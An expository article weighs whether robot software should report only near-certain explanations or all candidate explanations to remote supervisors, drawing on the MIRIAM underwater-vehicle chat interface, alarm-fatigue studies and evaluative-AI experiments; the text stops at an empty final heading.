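# Communicating uncertainty about robot behaviour to human supervisors: only what is certain, or all the options

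## How a supervisor asks a remote robot why, and what it can answer

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is a robot that surveys the seabed or inspects pipelines without a pilot. Partway through a survey, an AUV may begin to spiral upward. Its supervisor, who is in a control room on shore and cannot see it, asks why in a chat window. The AUV may be surfacing to get a GPS position, because GPS signals do not reach it under water, or it may only be moving to the shallower depth at which its plan lets it travel safely. Both reasons fit the few messages that have arrived from the vehicle, and the software behind the chat window cannot yet determine which is right.

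Many kinds of robots have a supervisor, a person who oversees the robot while it mostly acts by itself and who can question it or step in. Engineers who work with underwater vehicles usually call this person an "operator". A candidate explanation is any reason for the robot's behaviour that fits the available information. Designers must choose whether the software should give a reason only when that reason is nearly certain, or list every candidate, including doubtful ones.

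Under water, better engineering does not easily remove the doubt. Sound is the only practical long-range carrier, and it is slow and unreliable. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues, 2018) used modems in a Scottish sea loch that sent at most 13.9 kilobits per second over at most 3.5 kilometres. *Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) explains that a vehicle may also leave its provisional plan on its own at any time, for instance because currents shift or a sensor picks up a new object of interest. A surprising manoeuvre can therefore be a fault or the autonomy software working as intended.

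### The MIRIAM chat interface

The spiralling vehicle example comes from published work on MIRIAM (Multimodal Intelligent inteRactIon for Autonomous systeMs), a chat interface that Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh built with the company SeeByte. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018), presented at a robotics workshop that March, describes MIRIAM's explanations. MIRIAM runs beside SeeTrack, SeeByte's map display, and gets its data from Neptune, SeeByte's software for planning and replanning the vehicles' tasks.

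MIRIAM regularly collects mission and vehicle data from Neptune and stores them in a database. Hand-written rules turn a typed question into a database query, and fixed templates turn the result into a sentence, without a large language model. This design was partly the customers' choice. *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018), a later paper from the same group, reports that military and energy-sector users preferred formulaic replies to the variability of statistical text generation.

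The software can simply look up a battery level, but it needs a model of reasons to answer a "why" question. The developers built this model from the commentary of an expert, who watched videos of missions on SeeTrack and explained aloud what the vehicle was doing and why. They turned the commentary into a decision tree, with a behaviour such as "spiralling up" at the top, broad reasons beneath it and more specific reasons at the ends of the branches. When a supervisor asks why, the software checks the tree against the mission's current status and history, keeps the reasons that still fit, and attaches a probability to each. It uses the same model to answer "why not" questions. For example, if a supervisor asks why a vehicle is not taking a position fix, MIRIAM can reply that the rules forbid fixes during the current transit.

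The method works with any kind of autonomy, whether hand-written rules or a neural network, because it doesn't require access to the system's internal workings. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues also expected that the explanations should suit supervisors' mental models, because the expert belongs to the same professional group. A mental model is a person's internal picture of what a robot is doing and how it works, which they use to predict what it will do next. The researchers conceded that this match would not hold everywhere, and gave the example of a household robot, whose users and designers picture it quite differently. Another limitation is that the tree holds an informed observer's account of the vehicle rather than Neptune's own computations, so a reason can follow correctly from the tree and still be wrong about the vehicle.

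Early tests of MIRIAM focused more on questions about status than on questions about reasons. Robb and colleagues had 16 engineers from the original display's manufacturer follow a simulated mission at eight times normal speed and answer eight questions about it. Those who used the chat more tended to answer more questions correctly (a rank correlation of 0.72, after controlling for how much each person liked spatial diagrams). Everyone used the same interface, so the study cannot show that the chat caused the better answers. Three of the 16 wanted more detail from the chat, and two thought it sometimes gave too much. In the sea loch, Robb and colleagues connected MIRIAM to a real vehicle for the first time and found that communication was less reliable than in the simulator. Simulated vehicles were always within WiFi range, but contact with the real one came and went with the acoustic link.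 The prototype only supplied information, and supervisors still gave commands through SeeTrack.

### One question, asked twice

In the published dialogue, the supervisor first asks why the vehicle is spiralling down, and MIRIAM answers with high confidence that it is descending to the survey depth of 16 metres. When the vehicle later spirals up, MIRIAM's reply lists two possible reasons, a GPS fix and a transit to the safe depth of 5 metres, each with medium confidence. The supervisor waits, then asks whether MIRIAM can now confirm the reason. More data have arrived by then, and MIRIAM gives only the GPS fix, with high confidence. It is less confident about the purpose of the fix. When the supervisor asks why the vehicle needs one, MIRIAM answers with medium confidence that the fix comes at the start of a survey, to improve the quality of the data.

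Confidence here means the probability that the system assigns to its own answer. MIRIAM converts that probability into one of three labels: "high" above 80%, "medium" from 80% down to 40%, and "low" below 40%. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues set these levels in consultation with the expert. The bands are wide. If only one of the two reasons for spiralling up can be true and both are labelled "medium", each has a probability between 40% and 60%, which is close to a coin toss. A single "medium" label could also mean 79%.

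An expert's approval of the bands also doesn't show that the numbers beneath them are right. That depends on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answer is correct. According to Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a well-calibrated robot succeeds in 80% of the trials for which it reports 80% confidence. The equivalent check for MIRIAM would be to count how many of the reasons marked "high" proved true. Neither of the 2018 papers on its explanations reports such a count.

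The dialogue also helps illustrate the main positions on what software should tell a supervisor. Under certain-only reporting, the software states an explanation only when its confidence in it passes a high threshold. Under all-candidates reporting, it states every explanation still possible. A graded answer also gives several explanations, but marks how sure the system is of each. With a threshold of 80%, the three policies would handle the spiralling vehicle as follows.

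| Policy | First question (two reasons, each at medium confidence) | Repeated question (GPS fix at high confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain-only | No reason; at most a notice that the cause is not yet known | GPS fix |
| All candidates | GPS fix or transit to safe depth | GPS fix, plus any other reason not yet ruled out |
| Graded | Both reasons, each marked "medium" | GPS fix, marked "high", plus any remaining reason marked "low" |

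MIRIAM mixes these policies. Its first reply is graded. Its second omits the safe-depth reason, although a "high" label still allows an almost 20% chance of another explanation. Unless the new data had ruled that reason out, MIRIAM was by then working like a certain-only system.

### Newer systems

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly replaces the hand-built tree with language models, but designers still have to choose what to show the supervisor. *A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics* (Buchholz, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes AURA, another Heriot-Watt system. AURA runs a simulated copy of the vehicle on the same commands as the real one and raises an alarm when the two diverge by more than the usual error. One language model describes the discrepancy in words. A larger one uses technical manuals and engineering forums to rank the possible causes,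 and first presents only the most probable one, with its evidence. The others come up in the conversation that follows, in which the supervisor can challenge the diagnosis, add facts that the sensors missed, or ask the model to investigate other causes.

In water-tank tests, Buchholz and colleagues found that reaching a diagnosis took an average of 6.2 turns of dialogue when AURA had no past cases to consult, and 1.8 when it had five. They repeated each test only five times, and a single expert scored the quality of AURA's descriptions. They did not compare leading with one cause to showing the whole ranking, so their results give little evidence about which is better for the supervisor.

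A language model can give a fluent reason even when it has no data to support it. In *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations*, Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models whether a vehicle could inspect a structure and test its anodes. The vehicle had no manipulator arm, so it could do only the inspection. The best model was right in all five runs when given a structured list of what each task requires. Without the list, it was right in two of five, and the models typically erred by saying the whole mission was possible. In *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026), of NATO's maritime research centre, would let language models rank fault hypotheses for supervisors, but only as advice. They worry that such models reason poorly about cause and time, particularly when events arrive out of sync and are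 only partly observed. Their position paper draws on experience at sea and does not include an experiment.

Why-questions also seem to matter less to people than their prominence in the research suggests. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions that 100 people would put to household robots. Participants rated questions about how the robot would cope with hypothetical difficulties and how it makes sure its actions are correct as the most important. Why-questions had the second-lowest average importance. The participants were members of the public who watched short videos or read brief reports, and a supervisor with an expensive vehicle out of sight may well rank the questions differently. The researchers also warn that a language model may make up a reason unless the robot logs the relevant facts and the question-answering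 module can read them, and this applies to a supervisor's questions too.

### The trade-off as its authors posed it

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues ended their workshop paper by asking whether to favour completeness or soundness, a question they left for future user studies. They defined completeness as "providing all of the information, even if one is not 100% sure", and soundness as giving only statements with very high confidence.

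The first was that the right balance would vary with the domain and with people's expertise and what they need to know. Helen Hastie, one of MIRIAM's developers, later made a similar point from experience in *A question of trust*, a December 2020 interview with Turner. She said that expert operators like to know all the possible reasons but do not necessarily want all the detail, while a novice who hears a short explanation may feel that the system is not transparent enough for an informed decision.

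The other caveat concerned wording. MIRIAM could convey uncertainty with phrases such as "it is likely", as weather forecasters do. But informal feedback from users suggested that such phrases may lower confidence in the reporting system, and the authors thought they might not suit highly critical, high-risk situations. Informal feedback is weak evidence, though, and lower confidence is not necessarily bad if the system really is unsure.

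Whether it is bad depends on what the supervisor then does. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguished this from trust in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of people deciding with AI advice. They treated trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and noted that a person can trust a system more without getting better at spotting its errors. With the spiralling vehicle, a supervisor would over-rely by accepting "GPS fix" when the vehicle is in trouble, and under-rely by aborting a costly mission over a routine manoeuvre that the software had explained correctly.

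### Three meanings of soundness

The terms "soundness" and "completeness" in this debate come from formal logic, where a deductive system is sound if every statement it can produce is true, and complete if it can produce every true statement. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) applied them to explanations of a music recommender. It defined soundness as the extent to which each part of an explanation is truthful about the underlying system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness as the extent to which the explanation covers all of that system ("the whole truth"). An explanation is less sound if it describes a simpler model than the software uses, and less complete if it leaves out some of the software's reasoning. Kulesza and colleagues treated a confidence figure as one more piece of information, and added it to their explanations to make them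 more complete.

In the March 2018 workshop paper, soundness means very high confidence, which differs from soundness in the 2013 sense, and an explanation can have either property without the other. Telling a supervisor that a GPS fix is one of two possible reasons, each about 50% likely, is sound in the 2013 sense if those are the system's real estimates. A reason marked "high confidence" is unsound in that sense if the expert's tree misdescribes the vehicle. The 2018 trade-off therefore disappears under the 2013 definition, because an honest answer that states how likely each reason is can be both truthful and complete. Such an answer is longer, though, and perhaps less decisive.

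In an experiment published in November 2018, the same group used "soundness" in a third sense, to mean level of detail. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues called an explanation highly sound if it came from the ends of the tree's branches ("a GPS fix at the start of the survey, to improve the data") and less sound if it came from the top layer ("a GPS fix"). They reasoned that the top layer is a simpler model of the autonomy, and the 2013 paper had lowered soundness by using a simpler model. The analogy is loose, because the shorter explanation leaves out the purpose of the fix but is just as true.

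The explanations that participants rated most helpful to their understanding were labelled "low soundness, high completeness", which here meant that they gave several reasons, briefly worded. Because definitions of these terms differ, a reader who has the 2013 definition in mind could wrongly conclude that people are better off with less truthful explanations, and a reader coming from the workshop paper that they are better off with guesses.

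The condition labelled "high soundness, low completeness" is even easier to misread, because in the workshop paper's vocabulary that label would mean reporting only what is certain. In the experiment, the software in this condition gave one detailed reason, the one with the highest confidence at that moment, and broke ties using an order the expert recommended. It gave that reason even when confidence in it was only medium. A certain-only system would have withheld a medium-confidence reason until more data came in, and no participant saw a system do that.

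## The case for reporting only what is certain

The argument for reporting only what is certain starts from the supervisor's limited attention, which other work also needs. An uncertain report takes as long to read as a certain one, and the supervisor must also decide how much to trust it. If many uncertain reports turn out to be wrong, people begin to ignore the system, even when it is right. A system that reports rarely but is nearly always right would avoid this, and supervisors could act on its reports without checking each one.

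### The threshold rule

Let the threshold *t* be the lowest confidence at which the software will report an explanation. If only one candidate explanation can be true and *t* is above 50%, the supervisor gets at most one explanation at a time, because the probabilities of competing explanations cannot add up to more than 100%. With a threshold of 80%, the software at first reports no explanation for the spiralling vehicle, then reports one when its confidence reaches 80%.

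If the system's confidence is well calibrated, the threshold also limits errors. At 80%, no more than a fifth of the explanations it gives will be wrong in the long run. But the system gives no explanation when its confidence is below the threshold. Suppose a supervisor asks 100 questions, and the system's best explanation has a confidence of 95% for 40 of them, 70% for another 40 and 50% for the remaining 20. With an 80% threshold, it would answer only the first 40.

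| Threshold | Explanations given | Expected number wrong | Questions without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 2 | 60 |
| 60% | 80 | 14 | 20 |
| None (always the best guess) | 100 | 24 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 60% to 90% prevents 12 wrong explanations but withholds 28 correct ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong explanation does much more harm than a missing one.

Designers of warning systems face the same choice. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that listens for hazards when a vehicle's vision fails. Its designers set the warning threshold to keep false alarms within the number that people can tolerate. Even when they allowed false alarms in only 1% of the short stretches of sound that the system judges, it produced 58 per hour, or almost one a minute. Allowing 2% or 5% produced 107 or 262 per hour. These figures are rough because they come from only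 about six minutes of hazard-free recording.

### False alarms and the "cry wolf" effect

The best evidence that people stop listening to an unreliable system comes from research on alarms. People who have experienced many false alarms may respond slowly to later alarms or ignore them, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. A simple alarm also follows a threshold rule, sounding when the evidence of a problem passes a set level. A false alarm corresponds to a wrong explanation, and a missed problem to a correct explanation that the system withheld.

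In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students track a target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Some students had no alarm, some had a perfect one, and two other groups had an alarm that was wrong in 32 of 80 trials. The errors were all false alarms for one of these two groups and all missed failures for the other. The group with false alarms took an average of 1.91 seconds to report a failure, compared with 0.88 seconds for the group with misses. The gap was wider when the alarm correctly announced a failure, at 1.69 seconds compared with 0.37.

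This supports the claim that people act quickly on a system whose reports are always right. But students with no alarm averaged 0.82 seconds. The quiet alarm avoided the harm caused by false alarms, but it missed so many failures that its users were no faster overall than these students.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments that varied how often alarms were true, with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. In the first, 56 students had to decide whether to act on each alarm while also doing arithmetic, and they could not check whether it was true. When only 10% of alarms were true, students ended up acting on about 16% of them. When 70% or 90% were true, they acted on almost all. Of the 35 students for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of them.

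In the second experiment, participants could check an alarm against other data, and the cry-wolf effect was much smaller. The effort required to check made little difference, but the workload from other tasks did matter. The case for reporting only what is certain is therefore strongest when a supervisor is busy and cannot check reports independently, as is often true when supervising an underwater vehicle.

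Reports from workplaces suggest how serious alarm overload can become. According to a security company cited in *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026), teams that defend computer networks receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them, and say that 83% are false. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) reports that devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and that over 80% require no action. One nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025) admitted that if an alarm kept sounding for a patient who had been in hospital for days, they would silence it without checking. Another described a patient whose sudden drop in blood pressure went unnoticed for a time because someone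 had silenced the alarm.

Measured response times suggest a milder problem. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. Responses to high-severity alarms slowed by one second for every 128 additional alarms per hour, while responses to low-severity alarms slowed by the same amount for about every five. Confirming an alarm does not prove that anyone checked the patient, but staff seem to have kept responding quickly to alarms marked as high-severity.

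The comparison with alarms also has limits. Alarms interrupt people, whereas a supervisor usually asks for an explanation and is ready to read it. A short list is also easy to hold in mind. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* cites research that puts the capacity of working memory at about four items when people cannot rehearse them. Two reasons for a spiral fit within that limit, but lists for several vehicles at once might not. When a system marks two reasons as "medium confidence", it asserts neither, so it is not clearly wrong if one proves false.

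### Alarms that show likelihood in steps

Engineers have long tried marking doubt on alarms. A likelihood alarm has one or more levels between silence and a full alarm, much like MIRIAM's graded answers. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had people do a tracking task while deciding whether a display of four numbers contained a signal. They concluded that such alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks and do not necessarily demand more of it. The study had only four participants, and the benefit was partial. According to a later summary by Wickens and Colcombe, the likelihood alarm did not affect tracking, but it helped people detect signals when tracking was difficult.

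Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), then tested the idea on student pilots, 12 in each of two experiments. The pilots did a tracking task that stood in for flying while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come too close. Some alerts had one level, "conflict", and others added a middle level for borderline cases. The middle level brought no general benefit. In the first experiment, it did not make pilots better at detecting conflicts, and their tracking error was higher with it (282 against 265).

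So far this favours certain-only reporting, since labelling the doubt did not help enough to justify the extra attention it took. But the same study gives a reason not to set the threshold too high. In the first experiment, false alarms and misses were equally common. In the second, Wickens and Colcombe lowered the threshold so that there were four false alarms for every miss. The pilots' sensitivity, a measure of how well they told conflicts from safe passes, rose from 1.89 to 3.38, and their tracking improved too. The researchers could not fully explain such a large gain, and the two experiments used different pilots.

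About 70% of the alerts in the second experiment were still true, and the students in the chemical-plant simulation also acted on nearly all alarms at that level. A system can be right 70% of the time overall with a threshold well below 70%, because many of its answers will be well above the threshold. The risk that people will ignore a system after too many false alarms therefore justifies some threshold, but these results suggest that a moderate one may be enough to keep people responding.

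In four dissertation experiments, Colcombe found that a higher rate of false alarms made people worse at both tracking and a memory task, and that likelihood alerts did not make up for this. But other laboratory comparisons have found that people perform better with stepped alarms than with a single low threshold.

### Explaining only surprises, and only the key factors

Certain-only reporting limits what a robot explains by how sure it is. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) suggests also limiting explanations to surprising behaviour and the facts that matter to it. The study concerned household robots whose software chooses actions from explicit beliefs about the world, desires (goals) and intentions (adopted plans). Its 33 participants, students and academics, saw a picture of a robot in a kitchen and read descriptions of its behaviour.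 In one scenario, a person asks the robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first, without the cups.

Participants rated how surprised they were on a five-point scale, and each extra point multiplied the odds of their wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). They also rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation out of five. Explanations that gave the key factors behind the action, such as the dishwasher door being closed, scored highest, at 4.38. Adding a redundant action lowered the score to 4.06. Explanations that listed the robot's beliefs at length scored 3.88, and long lists of its intentions scored 3.34.

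Wang and colleagues turned these findings into a procedure. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions a person would expect next. When its next action is not on the list, the robot explains that action and adds it to the list, so it explains each unexpected sequence only once. The explanation gives the conditions that led to the action and the steps the robot will take to change them. The researchers ran the procedure in a simulated household but did not test it with users.

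The ratings support short, selective explanations, but they do not show that a robot should withhold doubtful ones, because every explanation was presented as fact. The lowest scores, 1.53 and 1.59, went to explanations that gave only a specific action or only a high-level goal, which counts against a strict certainty threshold. With such a threshold, the system in the MIRIAM dialogue would report the GPS fix but withhold its less certain purpose, which may be the context the supervisor wants.

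### The ambiguity of silence

The most serious objection is that a supervisor may not know why the system is silent. A chat window looks the same whether no explanation has passed the threshold, nothing unusual is happening, the acoustic link has dropped, or the software has crashed.

People often take the absence of a warning as good news. In the first chemical-plant experiment, the system showed a green light whenever it did not raise an alarm. In the three groups where that light was most reliable, every participant left things alone at least 90% of the time it was on. In the group where it was right only 41% of the time, some began to intervene, but only two did so nearly every time. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) gives an operator's failure to react as an example of the harm that apparent over-reliance on such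 systems can cause.

An answer that leaves out a danger can have the same ambiguity. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) tested a language model's answers about places under official weather alerts. Without access to the alerts, 26 of 69 answers described calm conditions or no immediate threat. With access, none did. The study judged the wording of the answers, not people's reactions to them, but it shows how easily an answer can sound reassuring when information is missing. A supervisor could also make the opposite mistake, taking silence for a fault and aborting a mission that is going well.

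Timing is another difficulty. Wickens and Colcombe point out that predictions become more reliable with waiting because more information arrives, which is how the firm answer about the spiralling vehicle was reached. But if the vehicle is in trouble, the supervisor may need to act before any explanation reaches 80%. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) warns that late requests for help can lead to long stoppages or failures that a robot cannot recover from.

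Jiang and colleagues trained a robot to alert its remote supervisor when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and help was likely to be useful. They compared it with a fixed rule that sent an alert if, for example, the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. In tests that included a study with people and a physical robot, the trained system explored more efficiently and sent fewer unnecessary alerts. The fixed rule was based on movement rather than confidence, but a confidence threshold has a similar weakness because it does not account for whether the supervisor could still use the answer.

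Defenders of certain-only reporting can partly answer these objections without giving up the rule. The software could report "I do not know yet" with certainty, and add when the last message arrived and that the vehicle is still climbing. Supervisors can read such a reply in a few seconds and tell doubt about the cause from a broken link, but it doesn't help those who must act at once.

However, if the GPS fix and the transit to safe depth are the only explanations left, the software can also be nearly certain that "it is one of these two", and that statement would pass any reasonable threshold. To exclude it, the rule must allow only single explanations to be reported. Certainty alone cannot justify that restriction, so the case for withholding the pair has to rest on the attention it would demand from the supervisor.

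## The case for presenting every candidate explanation

Supporters of all-candidates reporting accept that doubtful reasons take up attention, but argue that the supervisor can help work out which reason is right. The supervisor often knows things the robot does not, such as what a nearby ship has just reported or which part the crew replaced last week. This knowledge can help only if the right reason is on the screen.

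### How one outside fact can change the answer

In an example with invented numbers, the software gives the spiralling vehicle a 55% chance of heading for a GPS fix, a 35% chance of moving to its safe depth of 5 metres, and a 10% chance of having a fault carrying it to the surface. After enough time for the vehicle to have surfaced, a lookout on a boat reports not seeing it. The lookout would spot a surfaced vehicle three times in four, but could never see one at 5 metres. The report is therefore four times as likely if the vehicle moved to its safe depth as it is under either of the other explanations.

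Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities. The supervisor multiplies each explanation's old probability by the relative likelihood of the report under that explanation, then divides each result by their total so that they add up to 1.

| Cause | Software's probability | Relative likelihood of the report | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS fix | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Transit to safe depth | 0.35 | 4 | 1.40 | 0.68 |
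| Fault | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 2.05 | 1.00 |

The most likely explanation has changed from the GPS fix to the transit. A supervisor who had seen only "GPS fix" might have doubted it after the lookout's report, but would not have known which other reason had become more likely, or how likely it was to begin with. With an 80% threshold, the software would have shown no reason at all. An experienced supervisor might think of the transit unaided, so the list should help most when the right cause does not come easily to mind.

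The outside evidence need not be strong. In this example, evidence more than about 1.6 times as likely under transit as under the other causes would put transit first. To put the fault first, the evidence would have to be 5.5 times as likely under the fault as under the others. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) argues that when people are very unsure of the answer, a single recommendation does little to improve their understanding of the decision, so they have little choice but to rely on it.

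There is good evidence that people have useful information that software lacks, but less evidence that they combine it well with the software's output. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays, with or without an AI's probabilities for various conditions and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's probabilities did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

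Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both drew on the same X-ray. A supervisor could make the second error by counting the vehicle's depth on the map display as new evidence when the software had already used it. The AI's probabilities also helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. This counts against reporting every candidate, because the list contains several plausible candidates only when the software is uncertain.

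Software could take over some of this arithmetic. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes a prototype for diagnosing skin cancer. Users can add or remove evidence, move it between the "supporting" and "contradicting" groups, and see how each hypothesis scores. Evidence the user has confirmed appears in a different colour from evidence only the AI has extracted, which might also make double counting easier to notice.

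### The levels-of-automation scale

The choice between listing every option and selecting among them is older than chat interfaces. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a scale of levels of automation. In the ten-step version that later writers usually reproduce, the computer gives no help at step one. It offers a complete set of alternatives at step two, narrows them to a few at step three, and suggests one at step four. At the higher steps it also carries out its choice, at first only with a person's approval and finally without consulting anyone.

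All-candidates reporting corresponds to step two. Certain-only reporting corresponds to step four when a reason passes the threshold, and otherwise gives the supervisor no more help than step one. The comparison is loose, because the alternatives on the scale are actions and a candidate explanation is a belief about what is happening. But it brings out the strongest argument for the longer list. Whenever software removes an alternative, it makes a judgement for the supervisor, who cannot check that judgement if nothing on the screen shows it.

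The scale doesn't show that a lower step is better. According to a book chapter hosted by O'Reilly, the scale in the 1978 report was never intended as guidance for system design. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) also provides evidence against pooling ideas. In its simulation, 30 people worked at various levels of automation. They performed significantly worse when person and system generated the options jointly than when either did so alone. When the system also chose among the options, people had a lower workload and a better grasp of the situation, though performance improved only slightly. Reading a finished list is easier than building one with a machine, so the result for joint generation bears more on systems that invite supervisors to add causes than on those that only display them.

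### Evidence for and against each hypothesis

The computer scientist Tim Miller developed this position most fully in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He proposed that decision aids stop recommending an answer and instead give evidence for and against several hypotheses, with the person choosing which to examine. He called this "evaluative AI"; later papers also call it hypothesis-driven support. If one hypothesis is that the spiralling vehicle is getting a GPS fix, such an aid might show that the last fix was long ago, which supports the hypothesis, and that the mission rules forbid a fix during the current transit, which counts against it.

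Miller's argument is based on how people explain surprises. They notice something odd, think of possible causes, weigh each against the evidence and settle on one, at least for now. A recommendation interrupts this process and requires the person to judge the machine's reasoning as well as the situation. It can also cause fixation, in which people look for support for one hypothesis and neglect the rest. Explaining the recommendation does not solve this, because the explanation usually gives only evidence for the machine's choice.

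Miller wanted the aid to be selective. In his example of a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses, it highlights the three most likely. In a study by Rudolph that he cited, trainee anaesthetists who fixated on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about all of them did little better. The best trainees picked a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it. If the same holds for supervisors, seeing the evidence against each reason helps them more than seeing a larger number of reasons.

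Experiments on the proposal have had mixed results. Le and colleagues (2024), in *From Evidence to Decision*, asked 302 members of the public to judge whether houses had a low, medium or high price. People who saw evidence for and against all three made slightly more accurate probability estimates than people who saw a recommendation, and took no longer. They agreed with the model on 53% of the houses it got wrong, compared with 74% for people who saw a recommendation, but they also disagreed with it on 24% of the houses it got right, compared with 18%.

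In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), 375 people estimated whether strangers earned more than the median income. Those who could open evidence for and against made no better estimates than those who saw only a recommendation, and took about 52 seconds per case instead of 41. Only 63% opened the evidence in every round. Model accuracy may partly explain why these results differ from those of Le and colleagues, who chose houses so that their model was wrong half the time. Kornowicz's model was right in 15 of 20 cases, which left less over-reliance to prevent. Layout may also matter. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study, put the evidence inside the task interface, and about two-thirds of participants opened all of it.

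In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) studied how much evidence people require before saying yes by asking 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with simulated AI help that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs. Recommendations led people to require less evidence, while people using the hypothesis-driven design required about as much as people with no help. Benk and Miller regard the shift as a hidden bias. But people without help were already reluctant to say that a theme was present, so requiring less evidence was not necessarily worse.

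Only one of these tests involved experts under time pressure. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 trauma clinicians 12 simulated emergencies, with about two minutes for each. An AI summary of the patient's information plus a recommendation raised the odds of a correct decision by 80% over no AI support. The summary alone raised them by 26%, but neither that increase nor the difference between the two kinds of support was statistically significant. The summary did not set out evidence for and against each option, so the study tests Miller's idea only indirectly. Together, the experiments give more reason to think that withholding a recommendation reduces the AI's influence on people than that it improves their decisions.

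### Long lists and equal-looking items

Lists take time to read and more time to think about. Short wording reduces the reading time, and ranking lets a hurried supervisor stop after the first line or two, but neither does much to reduce the thinking time. In the word puzzles, people using the hypothesis-driven design took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people given only a recommendation. Pilots in research described by *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* said they would not trust an AI blindly, but they also rejected having to review every recommendation. Miller accepted that his approach would probably not lower mental effort. He meant it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore.

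Software can also shorten a list by choosing a varied sample. *Communicating agent intentions for human-agent decision making under uncertainty* (Porteous, Lindsay and Charles, 2023) describes software, applied to shipbuilding, that generates a complete plan with branches for different events, then shows a few contrasting examples of how it could unfold. For the vehicle, a list of the two most likely causes would omit the 10% fault, but a varied sample might include it because it differs so much from the routine reasons.

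Explanations listed without any indication of likelihood can look equally likely. If the supervisor in the example had started with a probability of one third for each cause, the lookout's report would still have made transit the most likely, at 0.67. But the probability of a fault would have ended at 0.17 instead of 0.05, which might be enough to make someone abort a healthy mission. Ranking the explanations only partly helps, since probabilities of 55%, 35% and 10% produce the same order as 36%, 34% and 30%. Showing the probabilities helps more, provided that they are accurate. However, Miller warned that they may make people fixate on the most likely option, much as a recommendation does, and suggested that an aid might withhold them. Withholding them makes the list less useful, because a supervisor with outside evidence needs them to update correctly.

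In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose ranking hypotheses and letting people challenge the ranking. Each piece of evidence has a weight and supports or attacks a hypothesis, and the software uses this information to compute how strong each hypothesis is. A user who disagrees can change a weight or add evidence, which updates the ranking. This is a position paper without a user study, and they say it is unclear whether existing methods would keep the ranking stable when the evidence changes slightly. An unstable ranking would be a serious defect for a vehicle whose messages arrive late and incomplete.

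### Who carries the blame

A list can also shift blame from the software's designers to the supervisor. If the software lists five possible causes and the fourth leads to the loss of the vehicle, the designers can point out that the right answer was on the screen. Shortening the wording doesn't prevent this. Ranking the causes may help a supervisor who acted on the top one, but it leaves a supervisor who had good reasons for choosing another more open to blame.

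A single answer has a similar problem. Some clinicians in the trauma experiment worried that going against a recommendation could have legal consequences or make colleagues distrust them. Mastrianni and colleagues called for clear policies on responsibility and liability. The organisation that runs the vehicle would have to set such policies however the software reports.

### The cause that is missing from the list

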